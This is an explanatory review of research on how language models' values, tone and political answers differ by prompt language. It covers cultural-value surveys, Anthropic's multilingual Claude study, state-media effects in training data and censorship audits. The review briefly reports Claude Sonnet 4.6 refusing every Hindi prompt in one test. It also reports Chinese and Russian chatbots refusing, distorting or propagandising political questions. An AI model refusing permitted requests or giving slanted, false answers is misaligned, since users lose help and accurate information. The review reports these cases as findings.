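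An audit of a very different kind of model supports this explanation. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) tested JEV, a model that returns a probability for each option and never writes text. They gave it the Hofstede questions in English and Arabic, with a description of a Saudi respondent, an American respondent, or no one. On a scale where 0 is the average answer with the American descriptions and 1 is the average with the Saudi ones, JEV's answers without a description were at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic, so switching to Arabic did not move them closer to the Saudi average.

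Asseri and Asseri repeated the test with eight versions of the request. Seven gave similar results in both languages. The eighth asked which answer a survey respondent would choose, with no further description of that person. In Arabic, this version put JEV at 0.53, about halfway to the Saudi descriptions. Language mattered when the question was about somebody else, whose nationality JEV had to infer. However, the endpoints of the scale come from JEV's own portrayals of Saudis and Americans, so the test doesn't measure how close it came to real Saudis.

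### The values models start from

Models have much the same default values in most languages. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 models with 15,000 people from nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It used two dimensions that summarize much of the variation in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress personal autonomy.

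The models responded to everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel recommendations, rather than a questionnaire. The requests came from a set of 60 that professional translators had translated into the local languages. People read the same requests and chose among replies that the researchers had written or edited to express different values. In the paper's example, someone struggling with a loss could get a reply that appeals to their faith or one that says healing takes time.

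In all five countries, people's preferences varied widely around a balanced average. Nearly all of the models' English replies leaned toward secular and self-expression values, and they matched only 41% of people's preference scores. French, Italian and Portuguese replies leaned the same way, though less strongly. In Hindi, some models shifted toward more traditional and survival-oriented replies. GPT-4o classified the replies. On examples with known labels, it was right 80 to 91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension, so small differences between languages could come from classification errors.

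The models were able to write the missing kinds of reply. When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four replies, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional one. When they asked a model to write four replies representing diverse values, 60% of the sets did, even though the prompt did not mention tradition or religion. A model that gives secular replies by default can therefore still know a good deal about other values.

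A shared default makes countries look more alike in a model's answers than they are. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, compared a model's civic and moral judgments in several languages with the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The model's judgments varied by language, but the distances between WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and non-WEIRD countries were smaller than in the surveys. Distances within each group were nearly the same as in the surveys.

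The model's judgments became less varied on personal and bioethical questions, where they clustered around values typical of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries. They also became less varied on anti-civic behavior, which the model judged strictly in every language. Attitudes to political violence were the exception and became more varied.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found a similar pattern for everyday manners. It asked models how appropriate people in a named society would find various kinds of behavior. Every model estimated less variation between societies than the survey had measured, even when the prompts named the society and were also written in its local language (30 scenarios, 16 societies).

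### The dispute over English and Chinese

The best-known evidence that a model's answers reflect the culture associated with the language of the prompt comes from Lu and colleagues (2025) in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 psychological tests in English and Chinese, running each test 100 times in each language. Dolan (2026) describes the tasks in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*. In one, the models chose between pairs of circles to represent a person's relationship with family or colleagues, with more overlap meaning a closer connection. Both models chose more overlap in Chinese. In another, they judged the argument that things made of plants are healthy, cigarettes are made of plants, and so cigarettes are healthy. They more often rejected the argument for its absurd conclusion when tested in Chinese and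 more often accepted its logic when tested in English.

These differences match what cultural psychologists report about Chinese and American people. They also extended to practical advice. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* reports that GPT preferred an insurance slogan about "your family's future" in Chinese and one about "your future" in English. When Lu and colleagues told the model in the English prompts that it was an average person born and living in China, its English answers came to resemble its Chinese ones.

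Sun and Wang tried to reproduce these results on eight newer models, including GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5, with 30 to 60 items per task and language instead of 4 to 21. They found no overall effect of language in any of their four main experiments. But GPT was sensitive to language in two tasks, DeepSeek and Qwen preferred the Chinese framing in one, and an extra experiment with the overlapping circles reproduced the original effect only for ERNIE. Sun and Wang conclude that the effects are unstable and depend on the model and task.

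Sun and Wang could not replicate the study exactly because Lu and colleagues had not released their test items. They also changed several things at once, including using different models and requiring them to justify every answer. In the task on explaining people's behavior, they told the models to respond as an average Chinese person in both languages. Lu and colleagues had already found that a very similar instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so finding no difference between the languages in this task does not contradict their results. The other experiments are better evidence against a general effect.

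Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, asked four models whether they agreed with 281 claims from the debating website Kialo. One claim, that governments should push for 100% renewable energy, counted toward long-term orientation on the Hofstede scale. Most comparisons between English and Chinese also showed no significant difference in values.

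Some of the significant differences were toward Chinese opinion and others were away from it. GPT-4.1's long-term orientation, which is associated with East Asia in Hofstede's data, rose from 0.18 in English to 0.64 in Chinese on a scale from −2 to 2. Chinese respondents accept unequal power more than Americans do, but DeepSeek-R1's score for accepting it fell from −0.22 in English to −0.43 in Chinese. The Chinese text came from Google Translate and no Chinese speaker checked it, so translation errors may account for some of these differences.

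Lu and colleagues may well have measured a real effect in two models from 2023 and early 2024. But if language models in general had a coherent Chinese personality, the effect should have held up better when the test items and models changed.

### Two small tests

Two informal tests seem to disagree about whether the language matters. In October 2025, Piper asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp 15 questions in six languages, some from the World Values Survey and others requests for advice. The answers were mostly uniform and liberal, with exceptions such as DeepSeek's advice on protests in Chinese. In every language, the models strongly disagreed that a son's education matters more than a daughter's. When they answered whether people who dress or identify as the opposite sex deserve equal treatment, they typically agreed strongly, compared with only 12% of survey respondents.

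The advice was just as uniform on some sensitive subjects. In Arabic, Chinese and English, the models' advice to a parent who wrote "My son says that he is gay. I don't believe in that" was to listen without judgment. Their replies to a woman whose husband had hit her said it wasn't her fault, whatever language she used.

In the other test, from March 2026, two GPT-5.4 models and two Claude 4.6 models scored topics from 0 to 100, with 20 runs per language. This is the test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every Hindi prompt. Homosexuality, abortion and premarital sex generally scored lower in Arabic than in the other languages, while Islam, Christianity and religion in general scored higher. Both companies' models showed these shifts, so a quirk of one company's training is unlikely to explain them. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave homosexuality relatively high scores in Chinese, so the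 models don't simply become more conservative outside English.

The format of the questions can explain much of the disagreement. If a model's support for something falls from 85 to 70 out of 100, a numerical score shows the change, but on an agree-or-disagree question the model would answer "agree" both times. In the March 2026 test, a model's scores for a topic typically varied by 4 to 7 points between languages, which would rarely be enough to switch its answer between "agree" and "disagree". Piper similarly noticed that answers to agree-or-disagree questions were very uniform, while open-ended questions left more room for differences.

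*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and other models yes-or-no questions from Swiss referendums in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the questions. The yes-or-no format may not be the only reason for this consistency, because the languages and subjects also differ from those in the scoring test. Claude was consistent on 93.8% of the questions and Mistral on only 50%, so the choice of model also matters a great deal.

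The topics differed as well. Piper asked about gender equality, which was also comparatively stable in the scoring test, as were democracy and free speech. Scores on abortion did fall in Arabic, but Piper's models typically declined in every language to say whether they agreed, so their answers could not show a difference between languages.

One test used a parent's question about a gay son, while the other had the model give "homosexuality" a score. Developers prepare models for conversations like the parent's, so post-training probably shapes that reply more firmly than the score. The model also had to score how positive the topic is "for society". In Arabic, it may treat this as a question about Arab societies, much as JEV's guess about an unknown respondent changed in Arabic.

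In the larger data set in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, changing the language moved models' answers in roughly the same direction as people's, but by much less. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the standard deviation of people's answers across countries was 59% of the mean, compared with 10% for models when only the language changed. In the models whose answers varied enough to compare, these small differences had an average correlation of 0.50 with people's. Researchers looking for large disagreements would miss differences this small, but they would find a consistent drop if they averaged 20 scores.

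### Does the language call up a local character?

The simplest version of the several-characters reading predicts that a model answering in Arabic plays an Arabic speaker and expresses views common among Arabic speakers. Most of the survey evidence is against this. When prompted in Arabic, models gave answers much closer to those of Germans and Americans than to those of Egyptians. Their answers came closer to those of Egyptians when an English prompt named the nationality. So the models have some information about Egyptian opinion, but prompting in Arabic alone usually does little to make them use it.

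*LLMs and Cultural Values* found that naming a nationality in the prompt worked better in English than in the local language. The reverse should be true if the local views belonged to a character that only the local language brings out. Asseri and Asseri found the same pattern with JEV, a model trained mainly on English text. Replacing an American description with a Saudi one moved its answers by 87% of the published difference between the two countries in English, but by 62% in Arabic, measured along the line joining the countries' scores. Asseri and Asseri trace most of this drop to the Arabic questions themselves. That looks like a weaker grasp of Arabic, as the uneven-training explanation would predict.

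A model could still have a separate character in Arabic that doesn't resemble the Arab public. People who write on the web differ from those who answer surveys, and post-training could have given the Arabic character its own liberal values. Comparisons with national surveys test only whether a model's answers match those of people in its users' country, so they can't show that the liberal assistant in Arabic is the same character as the one in English.

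Other studies test whether a model keeps its own pattern of values across languages, without comparing its answers with public opinion. *GYROval* gave eleven models the same items in translation. Changing the language shifted their scores much more than repeating the test did, but a model that was more secular than the others in one language mostly remained so in the other. The ranking of the models on personal freedom and equality was 90% as stable across languages as it was across repeated runs in one language. On the scale from sacred to secular values, it was 79% as stable. These results fit a model having one set of values that shifts with the language better than they fit it having an unrelated set in each language.

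The Hindi replies in the study by Zhang and colleagues are harder to explain. Uneven training easily explains a secular preference that weakens outside English, but a weaker preference should leave a model near the middle, and some models moved toward the traditional side. Hindi web text may shape the replies more where post-training has less effect, or those models may have learned to act as a more traditional assistant in Hindi. Training them further on secular replies in English alone, then checking their Hindi replies, would help separate these possibilities.

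## Does a chatbot's manner towards its users change with the language?

A model's survey answers may not show how blunt or encouraging it is when people ask for everyday help, such as comments on a business plan or advice on answering an angry friend. Anthropic's study of July 2026 looked at such conversations in the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. The users wrote their own messages, so translated prompts could not distort the comparison. But Hindi speakers and Russian speakers may ask Claude for different things, and much of the study's method is meant to separate Claude's behavior from that of its users.

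### From 3,307 values to four axes

The list of values came from *Values in the Wild* (2025), an earlier Anthropic analysis of 700,000 conversations. It identified 3,307 values in Claude's replies, such as professionalism and transparency, and human reviewers found the extracted values matched the conversations 98.8% of the time. A "value" here is a pattern visible in a reply. Anthropic does not attribute it to Claude as an agent, as The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out.

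For the new study, the researchers merged these by hand into 339 broader values. They then sampled 309,815 conversations from two weeks in May 2026 in which a user gave Claude a subjective task, one that called for a judgment or a trade-off. The sample contained about 5,000 conversations in each language for each of three models, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Sonnet 4.6 marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in every conversation. The researchers used the same process to record the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

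Comparing 339 values one at a time would hide any overall pattern, so the researchers used dimensionality reduction, a technique that combines values which tend to appear together into a few axes. In simplified form, a conversation's position on an axis is a weighted sum:

$$s = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if value $i$ is present and 0 if not, and $w_i$ is the weight of that value on the axis. Suppose that on an axis from rigor to warmth, encouragement and positive framing each have a weight of 1 and accuracy has a weight of −1. A reply that encourages the user and presents the plan positively scores 2, while one that encourages the user but also corrects a figure scores 0.

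Raw averages of these scores would mix differences in Claude's manner with differences in what users talk about. Suppose Claude is warm in 80% of conversations about relationships and 20% of those about business, whatever the language. If half of the Hindi conversations and a quarter of the Russian ones are about relationships, and the rest are about business, Claude will be warm in 50% of Hindi conversations and 35% of Russian ones, even though it treats both groups of users the same way. Anthropic therefore controlled statistically for the task, the topic and the user's own values. In this example, controlling for the topic would remove the gap.

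### Warm in Hindi, rigorous in Russian

In the real data, differences remained after the controls. The table shows the languages that Anthropic singles out at either end of each axis.

| Axis | Toward the first end | Toward the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference (accommodating the user's wishes) or caution (guarding against harm) | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigor | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
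| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candor (foregrounding uncertainty) or execution (giving a polished, confident answer) | Dutch | Indonesian |

Claude's replies differed most between languages on two scales, warmth versus rigor and candor versus execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humor, and more often affirmed the user's ideas and work. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence.

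English and Arabic leaned in opposite directions on all four axes. Claude comes across as a careful, candid adviser in English and an obliging one in Arabic, a coherent difference of the kind we would expect under the several-characters reading. But some of this pattern could be due to length alone. The shorter Arabic replies have less room for warnings, corrections and admissions of doubt, so a labeler would find fewer of them even if Claude's priorities were the same in both languages.

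Differences between the three models give an idea of scale. Anthropic measures them in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual conversations vary. Opus 4.7 shows the largest difference, averaging 0.24 toward caution. Sonnet 4.6 averages 0.14 toward deference, so the two models are 0.38 apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation is more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for identical models. A user would struggle to notice such a gap in a single reply. The study can detect much smaller gaps because each language's average comes from about 15,000 conversations, so chance would typically shift it by only about 0.01 standard deviations.

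Changing the language has a different effect from changing the model. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are also 0.37 apart on depth or brevity, but the languages differ least on that axis and on deference or caution. If the training that made Opus 4.7 cautious and thorough had affected only some languages, the languages should differ on these two axes in particular. That training therefore seems to have carried over fairly well between languages, and the differences in warmth probably have another source. This evidence is indirect because the averages for each language combine all three models.

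### The labeler and the users

One of the models under study, Sonnet 4.6, also assigned the labels. If it interprets routine Hindi courtesy as warmth, Claude will look warmer in Hindi than it is. Anthropic reviewed labels manually and also tested the labeling on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, according to The Decoder. If translating a finished conversation changes its labels, the labeler is at fault. Anthropic does not rule out some remaining bias. A translated conversation may also lack the idioms and courtesies of one that took place in Hindi, so the test could fail to show that the labeler mistakes courtesy for warmth.

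Anthropic's best argument for the method is that its results match what people already thought of the models. Users had complained that Opus 4.7 hedges, and Anthropic itself had described Sonnet 4.6 as warm. The Decoder objects that a match with Anthropic's own descriptions is not an independent check. These impressions are also about models rather than languages, so they lend less support to the comparison between languages.

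The controls may also miss differences between users. Anthropic mentions that age, profession, region and subtle differences in tone could influence Claude's replies. If Claude's Hindi users were mostly students and its Russian users mostly engineers, the same topic could call for a gentler answer in Hindi. The controls could also hide part of Claude's own contribution, because people tend to respond to warmth with warmth, and some of the "user's own values" may therefore be a reaction to Claude.

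The four axes capture about 15% of the variation left after the controls, which is not the same as the share due to language. Most of the differences between replies lie outside the four axes, and languages may differ more or less there than they do on the axes. The two ends of an axis are also not always opposites. Warmer replies tended to be less rigorous, but candor and execution could appear together, so Claude's lean toward execution in Indonesian doesn't necessarily mean that it is less honest in that language.

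Anthropic suggests two possible causes, the amount of training data and its composition. The amount fits the extremes on warmth and rigor, since English and Russian are high-resource languages and Hindi and Arabic are medium-resource ones. Composition could explain the same result if, for example, the English and Russian data contained more technical writing. Claude may also be following each language's conversational norms, and Anthropic leaves open how much of the variation is desirable.

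### The same request in six languages

An experiment can remove the differences between users by sending the same request in every language. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) analyzed real chatbot conversations and used the results to write 20 requests for advice, without cultural references, on topics such as health, business and education. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated the requests from English into Chinese, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew. Five small and medium-sized open models answered each version ten times, and another model, Cohere's Command A, scored the answers from 1 to 5.

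The answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were generally worse than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. This split follows the amount of training data, since the better three are high-resource languages and the others are medium- or low-resource. To check whether the judge was biased against Hindi, Jain and Chopra had some English answers translated into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English scored higher, even though the judge read them in Hindi.

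Two of the models, Magistral and Sarvam-m, are versions of Mistral Small 3.1. The Indian company Sarvam adapted Sarvam-m for users in India. Sarvam-m did better in English and Hindi than in the other languages, while Magistral did better in English, Chinese and Portuguese. Further training had changed which languages got good advice, as we would expect if uneven training explains the differences between languages.

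Jain and Chopra also translated all the answers into English and had a model assign each to one of six cultural contexts, such as Indian, Chinese or Western. The model matched most of them to the culture associated with the original language. It could have done this using details that survive translation, such as a currency or the name of a school exam, which need not reflect different values.

One of the models, Qwen3-14B, was also tested on more than 750 factual questions about 29 regions, and its accuracy for a given country varied with the language of the question. Adding random strings of characters to the questions lowered its accuracy, but the choice of string made little difference, so the variation between languages was larger than arbitrary changes to the prompt would produce. A model can therefore give different advice in different languages because it recalls different facts,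 even if its aims are the same.

### Personality questionnaires

A 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science* measured chatbots' manner more directly, by giving them a personality test. The test, the Big Five Inventory-2, has 60 statements and scores five traits from 1 to 5: openness to new ideas and experiences, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The chatbots were ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Mistral's Le Chat, according to PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, a Hungarian news article. Each took the test 30 times in English and 30 times in Chinese, and Le Chat also took it in French.

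GPT-4o's openness score was 4.74 in English and 4.03 in Chinese. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* used a related questionnaire and found almost no difference between model generations, with averages of 4.68 for GPT-4o and 4.69 for GPT-5. People averaged 3.98 in the comparison data, with a standard deviation of 0.66. Switching to Chinese therefore lowered GPT-4o's score by slightly more than one human standard deviation, from unusually high to about average.

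DeepSeek-V3 moved the other way and scored higher on openness in Chinese. If Chinese prompts produced a typically Chinese personality, the two models should have moved in the same direction. A badly translated questionnaire would probably also have moved both the same way. One possible explanation is that each model may have a single personality but answer more emphatically in the language its training covered best, and closer to the middle of the scale in the other. The openness scores of two models are too little evidence to establish this, but they fit uneven training better than they fit a shared national character.

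These tests may not measure personality at all. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren’t Human*, criticize researchers for applying the Big Five to models without questioning the assumptions behind it. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) say that earlier work relied mainly on what models report about themselves and rarely checked it against their behavior.

### Manner or values?

A chatbot can be warmer in one language than in another and still give the same advice. Suppose someone asks for comments on a café business plan that underestimates the rent. If Claude praises the idea warmly in Hindi and coolly in Russian but points out the low rent estimate in both, only its manner differs. If it leaves out the rent problem in Hindi to keep the mood pleasant, it puts the user's feelings ahead of their interests, which is a difference in values. Anthropic's axes don't distinguish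 these cases. Humor and politeness count toward warmth and correcting details counts toward rigor, so a shift from rigor to warmth could mean that Claude adds kind words or that it drops corrections.

In a 2026 mental health experiment, reported in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, GPT-4o's advice changed with the language. The model read about a friend with possible depression, with the key message in either English or Chinese. It then rated how depressed the friend was and how likely it was to recommend a therapist. The second rating averaged 81.2 in English and 72.3 in Chinese, with standard deviations of about 4 and 8 points respectively.

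The experiment also varied whether the people in the story were bilinguals in China whose first language was Chinese or bilinguals in the United States whose first language was English. The people's background had no significant effect on the recommendation, but the depression rating was higher for those in China (68.6) than for those in the United States (66.3). Presenting the message in Chinese, however, lowered the rating from 68.2 to 66.7. If GPT-4o had treated Chinese text merely as a sign that the friend was Chinese, the rating should have risen. DeepSeek-V3 also gave a higher depression rating in English, so one company's training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

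## Why do political answers change with the language?

GPT-4o recommended a therapist less strongly when the friend's message was in Chinese, but nobody can identify the texts that caused this. Political answers are easier to trace to their sources, because some governments write part of the news themselves, in set phrases that researchers can search for. Waight and colleagues (*Nature*, May 2026) found such phrases from the Chinese state in training data, then tested whether such text changes a model's answers.

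### How state media gets into a model

The Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to publish. Waight and colleagues combined 530,694 articles that earlier research had traced to such scripts with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. In the first of their six studies, they searched for text from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset derived from Common Crawl. They counted a web page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with an article that human readers generally suspected copying.

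About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. A similar search for text from Chinese Wikipedia found a twelfth as many. Among pages that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching pages were on known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the matching text.

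Outsiders can't search the training data of OpenAI or Anthropic, so the second study tested what the companies' models had memorized. The researchers took 20-word phrases typical of the state articles, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it continued with the other ten almost exactly. Five older models did so for between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. A model is unlikely to produce ten specific words without having seen them. *Memorization Evidence*, the team's later test of newer models, reports higher rates. Some of the increase may come from a change in method, because the researchers told only the newer models to continue the text without comment.

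A model can memorize a phrase without its answers reflecting the opinion in it, so the third study changed the training. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects from the same years, or web pages that matched neither. They saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents, gave each copy the same post-training in English, and asked it 144 questions about China. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favorable to the Chinese government than the answer of a model without the extra pretraining.

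If the extra text had no effect, the retrained model would win about half of these comparisons. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it won nearly 80% when the questions were in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favorable, but by less. Ordinary Chinese web text therefore accounts for part of the shift, and the state's scripts add to it. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and one retrained on 64,000 web pages both answered yes, while one retrained on 64,000 scripted news articles answered that China is a democratic country.

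The scripted articles were written in the simplified characters used in mainland China, but what the model learned from them also affected its answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, also large in traditional Chinese, somewhat smaller in Japanese and smaller again in Korean. This order matches how many tokens each language shares with simplified Chinese. English answers shifted too.

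The experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, an account of the research for general readers, says that recently added documents influence a model more. Llama 2 was trained on the scripted news just before a short round of post-training, whereas a commercial model's training data contains such articles scattered among trillions of words.

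### The same question in Chinese and English

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model either, so in the fourth study Waight and colleagues changed the language of the question instead. In late 2023, they asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that each pair was in the same language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer came from which prompt, chose the one that reflected more positively on its subject. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions. The second figure is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so translation alone did not make the Chinese answers sound more favorable.

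The fifth study found the same pattern using questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Waight and colleagues have since repeated the fourth study with nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using a panel of language models to judge the answers. *Model Audit* reports that every model still described China's leaders and institutions more favorably in Chinese.

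These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer is more favorable, not by how much. A model that consistently calls a politician "influential" in English and "respected" in Chinese could score as high as one that switches between "dictator" and "hero". A model can also score low because it strongly favors Beijing in both languages, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did at 59%. Its English answers describe China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", the party's own term. When models were compared with each other, V4 Pro had about 40 times the average model's odds of giving the more pro-China answer.

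The sixth study looked beyond China to 37 countries, from Turkmenistan to Norway. Each is home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language, so its government or press could plausibly dominate the political text in that language. Spanish would not qualify because many countries produce news in it. The less press freedom a country had, the more often a model's answer in the local language was more favorable to the country's government than its English answer. *Cross-National Audit*, which covers the same nine newer models, reports the same relationship.

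Waight and colleagues expect the influence of state media to be strongest where a language has little training text and is spoken mostly in one country. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media supplies up to 17.8% of all web data in some low-resource languages, with the highest share in Uyghur.

The six studies form a chain, but only some of its links rest on experiments.

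| Link | Evidence | Tested by experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| State-scripted text reaches public training data | Matching passages in CulturaX | No, but measured directly |
| Commercial models train on such text | They complete its phrases from memory | No, inferred from memorization |
| Training on it makes answers more favorable to the state | Extra pretraining of Llama 2 | Yes, in a small open model |
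| The effect is strongest in the language of the text | The same Llama 2 models, questioned in several languages | Yes, in the same small model |
| Commercial models favor China more in Chinese | The same questions in two languages | Yes for the effect of language, no for its cause |
| Other states with controlled media have a similar influence | Comparison of 37 countries | No, a correlation |

Until a developer trains a commercial model both with and without state media and compares the answers, nobody can say how much of the gap between languages in ChatGPT or Claude comes from state media and how much from other Chinese text. Waight and colleagues also point out that a company could close the gap, for example by translating every question behind the scenes, without removing the influence of state media on the model.

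### Refusals in Chinese and non-Chinese models

A government can also regulate the companies that build the models. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a security assessment. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally 100 times each. The questions came from lists of censored events, blocked Wikipedia articles and reports by Human Rights Watch, and covered subjects such as protests, dissidents and Taiwan.

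When asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused 60% (BaiChuan), 36% (DeepSeek), 32% (Ernie Bot) and 10% (ChatGLM) of questions. None of the five American models refused more than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, and about 22% of DeepSeek's were completely wrong, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Refusal rates don't capture this kind of censorship, and a user who has never heard of Liu would not notice it.

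Pan and Xu then compared refusals in Chinese and English to test whether Chinese training text could explain them. If it could, the models should refuse much more often in Chinese. They report that all models refused more often in Chinese, although GPT-4o's rate was about 0% even then. But the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models. The Chinese models refused far less often on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that they were not simply worse at answering or more cautious about everything.

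The developer's country therefore mattered more than the language of the question. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) had found that models' opinions of political figures varied with both the language and the developer's region, and varied most when both changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro's praise for the Chinese political system in English also suggests that the developer's country matters.

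Pan and Xu stress that their study can't prove that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, their only Chinese model from before the 2023 rules, refused least, which is what we would expect if regulation caused refusals. But it also came out of academic research, which may have made its developers less strict. Seven of the nine models date from 2023. The finding that developers matter more than language is also only about refusals. American models that almost never refuse questions about Chinese politics still change their tone with the language, answering more favorably in Chinese.

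### Russian and Ukrainian

Two smaller tests examine Russia's war against Ukraine and the politics around it. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026), from the Policy Genome project, tested six chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian on seven questions related to Russian disinformation. One question was whether Ukraine had staged the massacre in Bucha, where Russian forces killed civilians in 2022.

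Alice, the assistant from the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and refused 86% of the same questions in English. Samokhodskyi also recorded it answering an English question about Bucha correctly and then replacing the answer with a refusal (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *Russia's war in Ukraine*). Since the model had already produced the right answer, the refusal probably came from a separate filter that checks the text as it appears. This is good evidence that the company intervened deliberately, but it doesn't explain the Russian answers, which could come from a similar intervention or from Russian pretraining text.

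In *I tested Russia's AI. It knows the truth*, Samokhodskyi reports that DeepSeek answered accurately in English and Ukrainian but endorsed Kremlin narratives in 29% of its Russian answers, using terms such as "coup" for Ukraine's 2014 revolution and "special military operation" for the invasion. DeepSeek's Chinese developer has no obvious reason to train the model to use these terms only in Russian, so they more likely come from its pretraining text. An audit by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab, 2026) found that Common Crawl, a source of pretraining text, contains articles from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites. It also found signs that models had absorbed them.

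But 29% is only two answers out of seven. If two such answers were placed at random among DeepSeek's 21 (seven in each language), both would be in Russian 10% of the time. The typical Kremlin vocabulary makes a coincidence less likely than that, but measuring how often DeepSeek changes its account of the war would require many more questions, each asked repeatedly.

The four Western chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, never endorsed propaganda and answered 86 to 95% of the questions correctly. Samokhodskyi criticizes them for sometimes presenting established facts as matters of perspective, as when Grok called the question of who provoked the war "highly contentious". The published figures for these models combine the three languages, so they provide little evidence about whether language affected this tendency.

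*The Language You Ask In* (Smirnov, 2026) reports that a Western model, ChatGPT 5.2, changed its tone when the language of the requests changed. Smirnov gave the model the English version of a May 2019 statement in which Ukrainian civil society groups set out "red lines" for the newly elected president, Volodymyr Zelensky. In one conversation, Smirnov asked in Russian for a translation of the statement, then an analysis of its political meaning, then a description of the people who signed it. In another, Smirnov made the same requests in Ukrainian.

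The two analyses included the same facts, such as Zelensky's 73% of the vote and the absence of trade unions among the signatories, but differed on whether the groups that signed the statement had any right to make demands. In Russian, ChatGPT called them a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision" and concluded that the statement was not a defense of democracy. In Ukrainian, it called them a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" and their statement a classic example of "normative restraint" on those in power. Smirnov traces the Russian vocabulary to Russian state narratives about Western-funded organizations and the Ukrainian vocabulary to Western political science, and treats neither as a neutral baseline.

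Smirnov held only one conversation in each language. The three requests were not independent tests, because ChatGPT's earlier answers were part of the input for its later ones. If it happened to begin with a hostile phrase, that phrase may have influenced the rest of the conversation. After the first request, the input also included ChatGPT's own Russian or Ukrainian translation, and any slant in the translation could have carried over into the analysis. The contrast is striking enough to make the experiment worth repeating, but a second pair of conversations might have looked different.

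Chatbots that search the web may pick up a slant from the sources they find as well as from their training. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined the news sources cited by seven AI systems. When users asked in their country's language, 16.7% of the citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russian prompts led to 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as English prompts did. A model with the same views in both languages could therefore give different answers because it retrieved different articles.

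### Three causes that look alike

A model can describe a government more favorably in that government's language even when it doesn't search the web. Slanted pretraining text, deliberate post-training, and the model's guess about who is asking can each produce this effect. These causes have different implications for whether the model has one character or several.

The effect of slanted pretraining text is some of the best evidence for the several-characters reading. Chinese is a high-resource language, and the Chinese answers take a recognizable position rather than garbling the English one. The gap between the two languages was also wider in more capable models, when it should have been narrower if poor Chinese were the cause. In the 2024 tests, judges found the Chinese answer more favorable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, and in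 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o.

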